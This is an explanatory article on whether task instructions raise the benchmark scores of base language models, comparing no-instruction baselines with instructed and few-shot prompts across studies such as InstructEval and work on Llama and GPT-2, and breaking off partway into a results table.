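# Do Instructions Help Language Models That Were Never Instruction-Tuned? What a No-Instruction Baseline Shows

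## What is a base model, and what does it mean to leave the instruction out?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. It is released before the further training that makes a chat assistant. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is the best-known early example; later ones include the base versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Researchers test base models to see what pretraining (the training on raw text) has produced by itself, and they often phrase the test as a request, such as "Answer the following question" or "Is this review positive or negative?" But base models are trained to predict text, not to obey requests, so the request may not improve their scores. The simplest way to check is to delete the request, keep everything else the same and run the test again.

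### A model that continues text

At every position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens is the product of these one-step probabilities,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}p(x_k\mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}),$$

and training adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. To generate text, a program feeds in a prompt, picks a token from the model's distribution (at random, or simply the likeliest one), appends it and repeats, until the model produces a special end-of-text token or the output hits a length limit. Nothing in this loop sets the question apart from the reply. It is all one text.

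A base model therefore continues a question with the kind of text that tends to follow such questions in its training data. On a trivia page, "What is the capital of Egypt?" comes before "Cairo". On a geography worksheet it comes before "What is the capital of Kenya?", and on a forum it may come before a username, a date and a complaint about the question. The training data contain all three kinds of page, so the model gives each continuation some probability.

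In January 2022, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, gave reporters a widely used example of how GPT-3 responds to instructions. When GPT-3 is asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it may well write more requests of the same kind, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old, according to Kahn (2022) in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*. Leike said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern as though the prompt were text on some random webpage.

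Newer base models do this too. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) describes "completion traps". One prompt asks for an original solution to the troubles of Clara, a pre-med student with a part-time job and a heavy course load. Llama-3.1-8B replied with another question, about how Clara can decide what steps to take. Google's Gemma-3-12B continued with what reads like the rest of an exam sheet, promising partial credit for good ideas. Coding prompts that ended with the marks that close a code block frequently got no reply, probably because documents in the training data often end there, and the researchers had to remove the marks before they could run the test. These are chosen examples, so they show that the failure happens but not how often. A base model can also start well and then go off topic. In one case from *Reversible Foundations*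 (2026), a report on a base model with 120 billion parameters, the model spelled "necessary" correctly, then switched into Telugu and began an unrequested exercise in counting the written syllables of a place-name.

Instruction tuning shifts these probabilities. It is further training on pairs of instructions and good responses, and Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, write its objective as minimizing

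$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\text{response}_i\mid \text{instruction}_i).$$

Instruction tuning is still next-token prediction, but on a small, selected set of texts, and only the response counts toward the loss. After a request for a tiramisu recipe, a tuned model should write the recipe, not continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". Hewitt and colleagues used just 1,030 instruction-response pairs. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes a more extensive procedure, which used human-written responses and human rankings of the model's outputs to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Even this took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. Because that share was so small, OpenAI argued that the extra training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

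Tuned models can make the opposite mistake. When Cheng and colleagues gave them an unfinished sentence, the models sometimes produced a comment on the scene or a question about what the user wanted instead of completing it. The distinction between base and tuned models has also become less clear, because many recent base models were pretrained partly on instruction data.

### What remains in the prompt

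*InstructEval* (Ajith, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a test suite covering 13 open models and nine tasks, uses a prompt layout whose parts are easy to separate. The prompt begins with an instruction, which describes the task. Next come demonstrations, which are worked examples, each an input with its answer. The prompt ends with the test item, the input that the model has to answer. A template surrounds each demonstration and the test item. It consists of the words and marks that stay the same from question to question, such as "Q:" and "A:". A zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations, and a few-shot prompt contains a handful, six in *InstructEval*'s experiments.

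Here is a zero-shot film-review prompt in four versions. The template comes from their suite; the review and the ferry are invented.

```
NO INSTRUCTION
Review: Two hours of fine acting, thrown away on a script with no ending.
Sentiment:

GENERIC INSTRUCTION
Complete the following task:
Review: Two hours of fine acting, thrown away on a script with no ending.
Sentiment:

TASK INSTRUCTION
Is this review positive or negative?
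Review: Two hours of fine acting, thrown away on a script with no ending.
Sentiment:

IRRELEVANT SENTENCE
The ferry to the island leaves at nine.
Review: Two hours of fine acting, thrown away on a script with no ending.
Sentiment:
```

The version with no instruction is the null-instruction baseline. It uses the same model, items and scoring, and the rest of the prompt is unchanged. The generic instruction indicates that there is a task without specifying which one. The sentence about the ferry is a control for the extra words that an instruction puts in front of the review. If it raised the score as much as the task instruction, the meaning of the task instruction would be very unlikely to explain the gain.

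Even the null version reveals much of the task. "Review:" identifies the kind of text and "Sentiment:" names what to supply, so a person would know roughly what to write. But the prompt doesn't list the allowed answers. "Negative", "disappointed", "mixed" and "2/5" all fit after the colon, and a grader may accept only "Negative". Other templates in the suite reveal more or less than this one. "Tweet: ... Emotion:" is nearly a full statement of its task. The template for HellaSwag, a test of picking the right ending for a short passage, is "Sentence: ... Answer:", and the word "Answer" is a poor clue that the job is to continue the sentence. Deleting the template as well would remove most of these hints, but the model would then see only the review and would most likely continue it.

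Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, class the prompt "French: ... English:" as a direct specification of the translation task, though it contains no instruction in the sense above. A comparison with the null baseline measures what the instruction adds to hints like this that are already in the prompt. Six labeled reviews leave less for the instruction to add, since the labels show which answers are wanted.

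### Two ways to score an answer

Whether an instruction appears to help can depend on how the tester reads the answer off the model. One common method, log-likelihood scoring, never lets the model write anything. The tester supplies a fixed list of answers, appends each in turn to the prompt $x$, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\ell_i=\sum_{j}\log p\left(a_i^{\,j}\mid x,\,a_i^{<j}\right),$$

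where $a_i^{\,j}$ is the $j$-th token of answer $i$ and $a_i^{<j}$ stands for the tokens before it. The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. Every further token lowers the total, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so testers usually correct for length. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions with three options each, divides by the number of tokens. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), on benchmarks for base models, also gives a version that divides by the number of characters and one that subtracts $\log p(a_i)$, the log-probability of the answer without the question.

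The same paper distinguishes three layouts. In the first, the prompt doesn't list the answers, and the model scores the full text of each one separately. In the second, the prompt lists the answers under letters, and the model scores only the letters. In the third, the prompt lists the answers without letters, and the model scores their full text. The lettered layout is harder for a base model, because it has to pick up the convention that links "B" to the answer printed beside it.

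The other method is to let the model generate free text and then grade it, so the score depends heavily on the form of the reply. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the strict scorer looks for a letter between answer tags and gives zero to any reply without them. After looking at models' replies, the researchers added a lenient scorer that also accepts a bare letter, a letter followed by text, or a phrase like "the answer is B". Replies that fit none of these patterns still score zero.

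The two methods can disagree on the same item. Suppose the correct label is "Negative", and after "Sentiment:" the model puts 0.30 on a line break, 0.04 on "Negative", 0.01 on "Positive" and the rest on hundreds of other tokens. Log-likelihood scoring ignores the 95% of the probability that is on other tokens, compares 0.04 with 0.01 and marks the item correct. Free generation will usually produce something that is neither label, which the grader marks wrong.

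*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) found this failure in a base model's outputs on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The model frequently gave the correct answer and then continued into irrelevant text, often starting with the token that opened a new web document in its training data. An automatic parser can mark such a reply wrong even though it contains the correct answer. The paper traced the problem to pretraining, which had never rewarded the model for predicting the end-of-text token where it should stop.

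Hewitt and colleagues checked how often a model gives the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to another, random instruction. The base version of Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time and an instruction-tuned version 77.4%. Yet when the two models wrote their own responses, the base model won only 2.4% of head-to-head comparisons. Hewitt and colleagues attribute this to strings that aren't responses at all, which can have a higher probability than either response in the ranking test. The ranking test is also easy, because the topic alone often shows which response fits the instruction, as when one is a tiramisu recipe and the other is advice about a job interview.

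The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that log-likelihood scoring is the more common choice for models fresh from pretraining, because they lack the question-and-answer format that matching generated text requires. Free-text grading can therefore understate what a base model can do. Log-likelihood scoring also takes less compute. According to *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), it needs one pass through the model per candidate answer, while a written reply needs one pass per token. However, recognizing an answer is a different skill from producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests leave room for shortcuts that let a model pick the right option without being able to come up with it. Scoring fixed answers can therefore overstate a base model's ability.

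### How an instruction can help without obedience

In early 2021, Reynolds and McDonell proposed a reason why an instruction might help a model that was never trained to follow one. They argued that GPT-3 had already learned many tasks in pretraining, and that a prompt mainly serves to locate one of them. They meant this to cover demonstrations too, which most people thought were teaching the model something on the spot.

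Their evidence came from French-to-English translation, scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. On Curie, one of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to customers, the zero-shot prompt from OpenAI's own GPT-3 paper scored 18.7, and ten demonstrations in that paper's style raised the score to 27.9. The bare "French: ... English:" template scored 33.3 with no demonstrations, so the ten examples were probably not teaching Curie to translate. The result was less clear on the smaller model Babbage, where the bare template scored 23.5, well above OpenAI's zero-shot prompt at 15.9 but slightly below the ten-shot prompt at 25.1. Their evidence covers one task on two models, and they call it a single illustrative example.

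The failures are perhaps more telling than the averages. Reynolds and McDonell found that the bad outputs under OpenAI's zero-shot prompt were often not translations at all. The model had written another French sentence, or a row of underscores as if for a student to fill in. An explicit instruction doesn't rule this out. Given "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, the model can still produce more French, since the passage to be translated might well be longer than one sentence. Reynolds and McDonell recommended that benchmarks report scores both with and without outputs that don't attempt the task.

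*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) formalizes a related idea, and the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits it as the first to do so in Bayesian terms. In its setting, every training document has a hidden "concept". For a Wikipedia biography, the concept is the usual order of name, nationality and occupation. Predicting the document well requires inferring the concept from the text so far. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", the pattern that fits is name followed by nationality, so "Polish" is the most likely next word. The model's prediction averages the predictions made under each concept, weighted by that concept's probability given the prompt. The paper proves that the weight shifts to the right concept as demonstrations accumulate, provided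 that each demonstration carries enough information to outweigh the prompt's unusual format.

Their theorems concern demonstrations, but an instruction can enter the same kind of average as one more stretch of text. Write $u$ for the instruction, $x$ for the input, $t$ for the task and $y$ for the answer:

$$p(y\mid u,x)=\sum_{t}p(t\mid u,x)\;p(y\mid t,x).$$

The factor $p(t\mid u,x)$ is task identification, the weight the model puts on each task it might be looking at. The factor $p(y\mid t,x)$ is ability, the chance of this answer once the task is settled. The instruction appears only in task identification, where it acts as evidence about what kind of text this is. Bayes' rule shows how:

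$$\frac{p(t\mid u,x)}{p(\text{not }t\mid u,x)}=\frac{p(u\mid t,x)}{p(u\mid \text{not }t,x)}\times\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(\text{not }t\mid x)}.$$

An instruction raises the weight on a task if its words are more common in texts where that task is being done than in other texts. The model doesn't have to treat the words as a command.

This account is idealized. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits its training data exactly and that the data come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple processes in which a chain of unseen states produces the tokens. Their experiments use a small artificial dataset built the same way. Real models may not reason like this. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from the same year in which language models violated the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data is irrelevant. The property requires, roughly, that predictions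 not drift in a foreseeable direction as more data of the same kind arrive. The formula for instructions also assumes that the instruction has no effect on the answer once the task is settled. An instruction that asks for the working before the answer may well break this assumption by improving the model's performance on a task it had already identified.

In an invented example, the prompt is the single word "Egypt". The model puts a weight of 0.10 on "name the capital" and spreads the other 0.90 over lists of countries, encyclopedia entries, travel headlines and so on. On the capital-naming task, it is right 95% of the time. If the other kinds of text almost never continue with "Cairo", the model's chance of writing the right answer is about 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. Suppose that adding "Name the capital of each country." before "Egypt" raises the weight on capital-naming to 0.85. The chance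 becomes about 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81, although the model's knowledge of capitals hasn't changed. This shift takes the odds of capital-naming from 1:9 to 17:3, so the instruction must be 51 times as likely to precede "Egypt" in capital-naming texts as in all the others. That ratio seems reasonable for a worksheet heading.

Here the instruction raises the score by the change in weight times the ability, 0.75 × 0.95. For a country whose capital the model gets right only 5% of the time, the same change in weight raises the score from 0.005 to about 0.04, and wording that only helps the model identify the task cannot raise it above 0.05. A score of 0.095 could come from a model that knows the capital but rarely attempts the task, or from one that always attempts the task but is wrong nine times in ten. One way to tell these apart is to change the prompt but not the model.

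The scoring method also matters. Suppose the tester compares the probabilities of "Cairo", "Lagos", "Tunis" and "Nairobi" after the bare word "Egypt". At 0.095, "Cairo" very likely already has the highest probability of the four, so the instruction that added 71 percentage points in free text would add nothing to the score on this item.

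## Does adding an instruction raise a base model's score?

In 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI ran a small test of this on GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, they had it summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. After each article they put "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which people online usually write just before a short summary. The model wrote 100 tokens, and they kept the first three sentences. Then they repeated the test without the hint. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap in words and phrases with a reference summary. The average score was 21.40 with the hint and 15.03 without it, a difference of 6.4 points.

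Both scores are low. Picking three sentences at random from the article scored 20.98, and copying the first three scored 31.55. The hint raised GPT-2 from far below the random-sentence score to about level with it. Without the hint, nothing marks the end of the article, and the model probably continues the news story. Radford and colleagues concluded that natural language can trigger task-specific behavior in a language model, and the drop without the hint supports that. But they tried only one hint. Another phrase that signals the end of the article, such as "Reader comments:", might have recovered some of the 6.4 points without mentioning a summary.

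"TL;DR:" is also an unusual instruction, because it gives no command and sits where a template would normally have "Summary:". Deleting it left only the article, so the 6.4-point drop reflects the loss of every cue in the prompt. A no-instruction baseline that kept "Summary:" would probably have shown a smaller drop.

Radford and colleagues had a reason to expect some effect. They speculated that a large enough model would learn tasks from web pages that happen to demonstrate them. For instance, their training data contained a news story that quotes a politician in French, then gives the English after the words "which translates as". A model that predicts such pages well has to learn what tends to follow those words.

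### Literal instructions to GPT-2

The same model, GPT-2, did very badly with explicit instructions. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) told it to write the *n*th word of a sentence, and it got 2.0% right. Writing "the" every time would have scored 6.4%. On the *n*th character it scored 1.3%, against 13.8% for always writing "e". When told to list all the nouns in a sentence, it succeeded on 9 of 100 sentences, most of them short. The hardest tasks used the guidelines that crowdworkers had followed to build three well-known language datasets. GPT-2 produced valid questions about a set of news highlights 4.2% of the time and scored less than 1% on the other two datasets.

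Efrat and Levy were also lenient. They refined the wording of every instruction using a few sample inputs, ignored any text after a valid answer, and reported the higher score from two decoding methods.

Many of GPT-2's errors look like continuations of the prompt. It added more highlights in 24% of its outputs for the news task and wrote more instructions in 19% of its outputs for a photo-caption task. It repeated the sentence or the instruction in 46% of its outputs on the *n*th-word task and 59% on the *n*th-character task. The news guidelines forbade "why" questions and some "how" questions, but 49% of the outputs contained at least one.

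Efrat and Levy never ran the tasks without instructions, so their scores don't show how much the instructions helped. The instructions probably helped somewhat, since a sentence on its own is rarely followed by a list of its nouns. On the *n*th-word task, a run without instructions would make little sense, because only the instruction specifies which word to write. One change to the prompts comes close to a controlled comparison. The original guidelines relied on the layout of a web page, with a box labeled "Ask a question here". GPT-2 scored 0% on all three dataset-writing tasks until Efrat and Levy replaced such cues with text like "Write questions about them:".

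The Bayesian account of instructions suggests why "TL;DR:" would work so much better than "Write the fourth word from the sentence". "TL;DR:" comes before summaries all over the web, so it is strong evidence that a summary comes next. Hardly any page has an order to write the fourth word of a sentence followed by that word. GPT-2 may also be unable to count words even when it has identified the task, but that would not explain an output that just repeats the prompt.

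### GPT-3 and the stray symbols

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, on recovering words that had a random symbol or space between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". Brown and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of demonstrations, with and without a task description, for models of several sizes. Accuracy rose with the description and with the number of demonstrations, and larger models made better use of both. They did not quantify how much of the improvement came from the description.

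Their other results on this task suggest that the description helped much less than even one demonstration. With the description alone, the full 175-billion-parameter model recovered 8.26% of the words. One demonstration raised this to 45.4%, and up to 100 demonstrations raised it to 67.2%.

However, the description fit the task poorly. It asked the model to "unscramble the letters into a word", although the letters were already in the right order and the model only had to remove the symbols. OpenAI used the same sentence for all five of its word puzzles, including one with words spelled backwards. The model might have scored higher than 8.26% with a more accurate description.

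Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was learning these puzzles from the demonstrations, since it could rarely solve them without any and they were unlikely to have appeared in its training data. But a model that could already strip out symbols might also have failed when given a prompt to unscramble letters. In that case, the first demonstration mostly corrected the prompt's description of the task, which is closer to Reynolds and McDonell's view that demonstrations help a model locate a task it has already learned. On words spelled backwards, by contrast, GPT-3 scored 0.09% with no demonstrations, 0.48% with one and 0.44% with many. It seems to have lacked the ability, and no prompt in the test could make up for that.

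### InstructEval: seven ways to choose an instruction

These early tests covered only a handful of tasks on two models. In *InstructEval*, Ajith and colleagues tested 13 base models on nine tasks. The models came from the BLOOM, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and OPT families and had 1.1 to 20 billion parameters. Five of the tasks were text classification, two were multiple-choice and two were trivia quizzes where the model wrote the answer itself.

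Ajith and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing the instruction, one of which was to have none. The second used a generic line such as "Solve the following task:". The third used instructions from PromptSource, a public collection of prompts that people wrote for particular datasets. The fourth, called "ad hoc", used randomly chosen ChatGPT paraphrases of PromptSource instructions. The fifth used the paraphrase whose wording the tested model could best predict. The last two were automatic. In APE, a language model writes an instruction to match some solved examples. RLPrompt uses reinforcement learning to search for any string of tokens that raises the score, and for one news task it produced "Tools undergradCam firmwareCam". Ajith and colleagues ran every method with five random seeds and averaged the results.

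Accuracy differed far more between models and between tasks than between instructions. To keep those differences from swamping the comparison, they used a measure called mean relative gain. For a given task, let $s_{m,i}$ be the accuracy of model $m$ with method $i$, and let $\bar{s}_m$ be that model's average accuracy over all the methods. Then

$$r_{m,i}=100\times\frac{s_{m,i}-\bar{s}_m}{\bar{s}_m},$$

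and the mean relative gain of method $i$ is the average of $r_{m,i}$ over the models.

Suppose three methods give one model accuracies of 20%, 25% and 30%. The average is 25%, so the gains relative to it are −20%, 0 and +20%. If the same methods give a second model 80%, 85% and 90%, the gains are −5.9%, 0 and +5.9%. The best and worst methods differ by ten percentage points on both models, but the gains are more than three times as large on the weaker one. A large gain may therefore be a difference of only a few percentage points on a task where every score is low.

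Zero on this scale is the average score of the methods tested, not the score with no instruction, so a method can have a positive gain and still do worse than the null baseline. The gains on each task also add up to zero, so one very bad method raises the gains of all the others. On the news task AG News, APE had a zero-shot gain of −15.63 and the null method had +2.26. Without APE, the null method would be roughly 0.3% below the average of the remaining methods.

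Here are the gains for three of the seven methods.

| Task | Zero-shot: null | Zero-shot: generic | Zero-shot: PromptSource | Six examples: null | Six examples: generic | Six examples: PromptSource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | +2.26 | +3.55 | +5.81 | +4.09 | +5.16 | +0.83 |
| ANLI (does one statement follow from another?) | +1.07 | −0.39 | +1.38 | −0.22 | −0.20 | +0.14 |
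| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | +2.48 | +0.03 | −0.65 | +0.87 | −0.10 | −0.79 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | −3.52 | +1.69 | +4.34 | −0.80 | +0.45 | +0.39 |
| Emotion (tweets) | −5.30 | +2.39 | +5.13 | +5.89 | +4.84 | −4.39 |
| HellaSwag (pick the ending) | +2.54 | −0.13 | −1.54 | +0.17 | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | +5.94 | −1.67 | −3.42 | +1.33 | −0.18 | −0.94 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −3.08 | −1.52 | +17.02 | +0.45 | +0.11 | −0.36 |
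| NQ-Open (factual questions) | −25.67 | −5.99 | +22.15 | −0.02 | +0.11 | +0.61 |

### Without examples, a hand-written instruction usually helps

In the zero-shot runs, PromptSource had the highest gain on six of the nine tasks, and the null method had the highest on the other three.

The gains differ most on NQ-Open, where PromptSource gained 22.15% and the null method lost 25.67%. A model with exactly those gains would score 1.64 times as high with the hand-written instruction as with no instruction. But small base models answer few of these questions correctly under any prompt. In Brown and colleagues' zero-shot tests, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got 7.8% on Natural Questions, the dataset behind NQ-Open, and 41.8% on TriviaQA. If the methods averaged 8% on NQ-Open, the two gains would mean accuracies of 9.8% and 5.9%, less than four points apart. If they averaged 42% on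 TriviaQA, the smaller gains there would mean 49.1% and 40.7%, more than eight points apart. These conversions are rough because *InstructEval* used different models, but they show that comparing gains across tasks is misleading.

Part of the benefit on NQ-Open came from wording unrelated to trivia. Generic instructions had a gain of −5.99, so they closed about 40% of the gap between null and PromptSource. A line like "Find the answer below:" may be enough to make the text look like a quiz, where short answers follow questions.

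The two trivia tasks, which are also the only ones where the model has to write its own answer, benefit most from a hand-written instruction. This fits the idea that an instruction mostly steers the kind of text a base model produces, which matters less when the task supplies a fixed set of answers. But that can't be the whole explanation, because NQ-Open and TriviaQA use the same template, yet the null method was only slightly below average on TriviaQA.

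The null method won on BoolQ, HellaSwag and CosmosQA. A plausible reason for the HellaSwag result is that the task is to continue a passage, which a base model does anyway, so an instruction adds little and might make the text look like something else. It is less clear why the null method did so well on CosmosQA, where its gain was +5.94 against −3.42 for PromptSource.

Ajith and colleagues also split the results by model size, and the null method did better against PromptSource among the larger models. PromptSource's gain exceeded the null method's by 5.7 on classification and 40.9 on trivia for models below 6 billion parameters, but by only 1.6 and 25.9 for models at or above that size. On multiple choice, where the null method was ahead, its lead grew from 3.9 to 10.0. This may mean that larger models need less help to identify these tasks. But the larger group had only six models, including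 both LLaMA models, so the difference could also come from the model families.

### With examples, the instruction adds little

With six demonstrations in the prompt, the null method had the highest gain on four tasks, and no other method led on more than one. It also beat PromptSource on six of the nine tasks, the reverse of the zero-shot result.

Most of the margins are tiny. On NQ-Open, the gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 48% to about 1%. For models with at least 6 billion parameters, the gap was 2.9% on classification, 1.2% on multiple choice and 1.1% on trivia. These gaps are relative, so at an accuracy of 40%, a gap of 1.1% is less than half a percentage point.

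The choice of demonstrations affected accuracy more than the instruction did. When Ajith and colleagues used the null method with different random sets of six demonstrations, the standard deviation of accuracy ranged from 2.3 points on NQ-Open to 8.1 points on CosmosQA. Given that variation, the null method's lead on TriviaQA, 0.45 to 0.11 for the next-best method, means very little. Ajith and colleagues suggest that people who have demonstrations may do best to leave the instruction out. A safer conclusion is that leaving it out barely lowered scores in most of these tests.

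They suggest this happens because demonstrations already convey most of the task, and an instruction the model doesn't understand is noise that can lower its score.

The first part has good support, and there is now a formal argument for it. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, extend the Bayesian account to prompts that have both an instruction $u$ and $N$ demonstrations $(x_n,y_n)$. In their model, the log-odds of the right task $t^*$ against a rival $t$, given the whole prompt, are a sum:

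$$\log\frac{p(t^*\mid x)}{p(t\mid x)}+\log\frac{p(u\mid t^*)}{p(u\mid t)}+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(x_n,y_n\mid t^*)}{p(x_n,y_n\mid t)},$$

where $x$ is the test item. The instruction contributes one fixed term. The demonstrations contribute a term each, so their total keeps growing as long as they favor the right task.

Suppose the right task and one alternative start out equally likely, each demonstration favors the right task by 3 to 1, and a good instruction favors it by 20 to 1. With no demonstrations, the instruction raises the probability of the right task from 50% to 95%. Six demonstrations alone raise it to 99.9% (odds of 729 to 1), so adding the instruction barely changes it. A bad instruction that favors the alternative by 20 to 1 would lower the probability to 5% with no demonstrations, but only to about 97% with six.

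Tong and colleagues tried something like the bad instruction on Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model than any in *InstructEval*. They gave it addition problems with a multiplication sign in place of the plus sign. As they added demonstrations, the probabilities of the correct digits swung widely at first and then steadied. When the wrong sign changed from one demonstration to the next, the probabilities were still swinging near 50 demonstrations. This fits the theory, but the test used a single addition problem, and an arithmetic sign is very different from a written instruction.

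The demonstrations also have to distinguish the intended task from other possible tasks. Tong and colleagues point out that "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city". On a task that matched countries with sports, the same Qwen model scored 60% with eight demonstrations that pointed to one rule and 20% with eight ambiguous ones.

The second part of the explanation, that a misread instruction acts as noise, fits *InstructEval*'s results less well. If extra words hurt only because the model can't use them, generic instructions should hurt too. But with six demonstrations, generic instructions did about as well as no instruction on AG News and Emotion, the two tasks where the instruction mattered most. RLPrompt's strings did too, with gains of +5.13 and +4.90, although its search had selected them because they worked.

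Only the three methods that draw on PromptSource did badly on Emotion with demonstrations. PromptSource had a gain of −4.39, the ad hoc paraphrases −5.63 and the least surprising paraphrases −6.79. APE, which also produces task descriptions in ordinary English, had a gain of +1.17. Without demonstrations, PromptSource was the best method on Emotion. So the content of the PromptSource instructions probably caused the poor results, perhaps because it suggested different labels or a different answer format from the demonstrations.

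APE's result on AG News suggests the same thing. One of its instructions was to sort articles into World, U.S., Business, Sci/Tech or Sports, but AG News has no U.S. category. APE was by far the worst method on this task, with a gain of −15.63 without demonstrations and −15.43 with six. One sample instruction isn't enough to show that wrong labels caused the drop. If the instruction had only made the wrong task look more likely, the six demonstrations should have reduced the drop, but they made almost no difference. Either the demonstrations were weak evidence about the labels, or the instruction also changed how the model answered once it had identified the task.

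### A later test with the opposite result

Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*, found that a task instruction still helped when the prompt had four demonstrations. They tested seven base models, from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to Llama-2-70B, and three tuned models on ten datasets with 100 test items each. Some prompts had a short question after every input, such as "Which emotion is expressed in this tweet?", and others had only the inputs and labels. The scores below are averages over the ten datasets, in points.

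| Base model | Demonstrations only | With task instruction | Demonstrations with questions | With questions and task instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 28.1 | 30.4 | 37.1 | 40.7 |
| GPT-J-6B | 34.9 | 37.1 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| Llama-7B | 40.8 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| Pythia-12B | 33.7 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 38.9 |
| OPT-30B | 38.3 | 40.9 | 40.8 | 45.6 |
| OPT-66B | 38.6 | 43.7 | 43.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 49.1 | 55.9 | 61.7 | 64.5 |

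(For OPT-66B with demonstrations only, Shivagunde and colleagues also report 39.6.)

When the prompt had no questions, the task instruction raised every model's score by 2.2 to 6.8 points, with the largest gain for Llama-2-70B. This seems to contradict *InstructEval*, but the prompts were quite different. *InstructEval* kept words like "Tweet:" and "Emotion:" around every example. Here a demonstration was just a tweet followed by a label, so the instruction added more information that the examples lacked.

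The instructions also listed the allowed answers, which four demonstrations can't always cover. In the emotion prompt that Shivagunde and colleagues print, the instruction lists six emotions, but the demonstrations show only sadness, anger, joy and love. The test tweet is "I feel so nervous for them." The right label is presumably "Fear", which appears only in the instruction. The classification tasks were scored by exact match, so a model that answered "Nervous" would have been marked wrong.

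The missing template explains only part of the difference. The question after each input serves much of a template's purpose, yet adding the task instruction to prompts with these questions still raised scores by 1.4 to 4.8 points on six of the seven models, while Pythia-12B's score fell by 2.2 points. With four to six demonstrations, an instruction seems to help when it contains something that the demonstrations and the template leave out, such as the full list of labels.

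Shivagunde and colleagues also tested more directly whether noise lowers scores, by replacing the task instructions and the questions with random words. Six of the seven base models scored higher with the random words than with demonstrations alone. The seventh, Llama-2-70B, scored 48.2 with the random words and 49.1 with demonstrations alone. Meaningless text in the prompt therefore did little or no harm to these models, which makes it less likely that noise caused the bad results in *InstructEval*.

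Their zero-shot results are hard to interpret because the scores are so close to zero. They report these results for four base models, from GPT-2 XL to OPT-66B. With the bare test item, the models scored between 0.9 and 4.7, and adding the task instruction lowered every score. With no demonstration to copy, the models almost never produced an answer that the scorer would accept, so the lower scores don't show whether the instruction made the right task more likely.

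### How far the results carry over

*InstructEval* tested models that were current in 2023 and are small by today's standards. LLaMA was the newest family among them, and its results follow the general pattern. On zero-shot classification, PromptSource had a gain of +10.01 on the LLaMA models, compared with +4.02 for the null method. With six demonstrations, the null method won four tasks, more than any other method. These results give some reason to expect the pattern to hold for somewhat better models, but they come from only two models in one family.

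The prompts and tasks also limit how far these results apply. Even the null prompts used a template that often nearly named the task, and seven of the nine tasks have a fixed set of answers, which leaves an instruction less room to help. Someone who types a request into a base model usually doesn't include a line like "Sentiment:" and wants a written reply, so an instruction could easily matter more there.

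We know of no equally broad test on larger base models from 2025 or 2026. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) includes two small base models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, but it addresses a different question. Its researchers recorded the internal activity that instructions produce in a model and added it to runs that had no instruction. In the best models, this raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The method worked on Llama-3.2-3B and less well on Llama-3.1-8B.

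## What if only the instruction says which task is meant?

In *InstructEval*, instructions made small differences partly because templates like "Tweet: ... Emotion:" already made the task nearly explicit. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), by Guy Davidson and colleagues at Meta and New York University, used a template that reveals almost nothing about the task. Every question has the form "Q: Egypt" with "A:" on the next line, whatever the task.

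The test had 50 short tasks. Some require a fact or a translation, such as a country's capital or the Spanish for an English word. Others require a different form of a word, such as a verb's past tense. Another 24 give a list of three or five words and require one of them, such as the last or the first in alphabetical order. Each model received the questions alone, after an instruction like "Map country names to their capitals", or after ten demonstrations with no instruction. The question alone is the null-instruction baseline. The scores below are average accuracies over the tasks, in percent. OLMo-2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the other models are Meta's.

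| Model | Bare question | Five best instructions (average) | Best instruction | Ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 18 | 55 | 63 | 66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, tuned | 16 | 66 | 72 | 69 |
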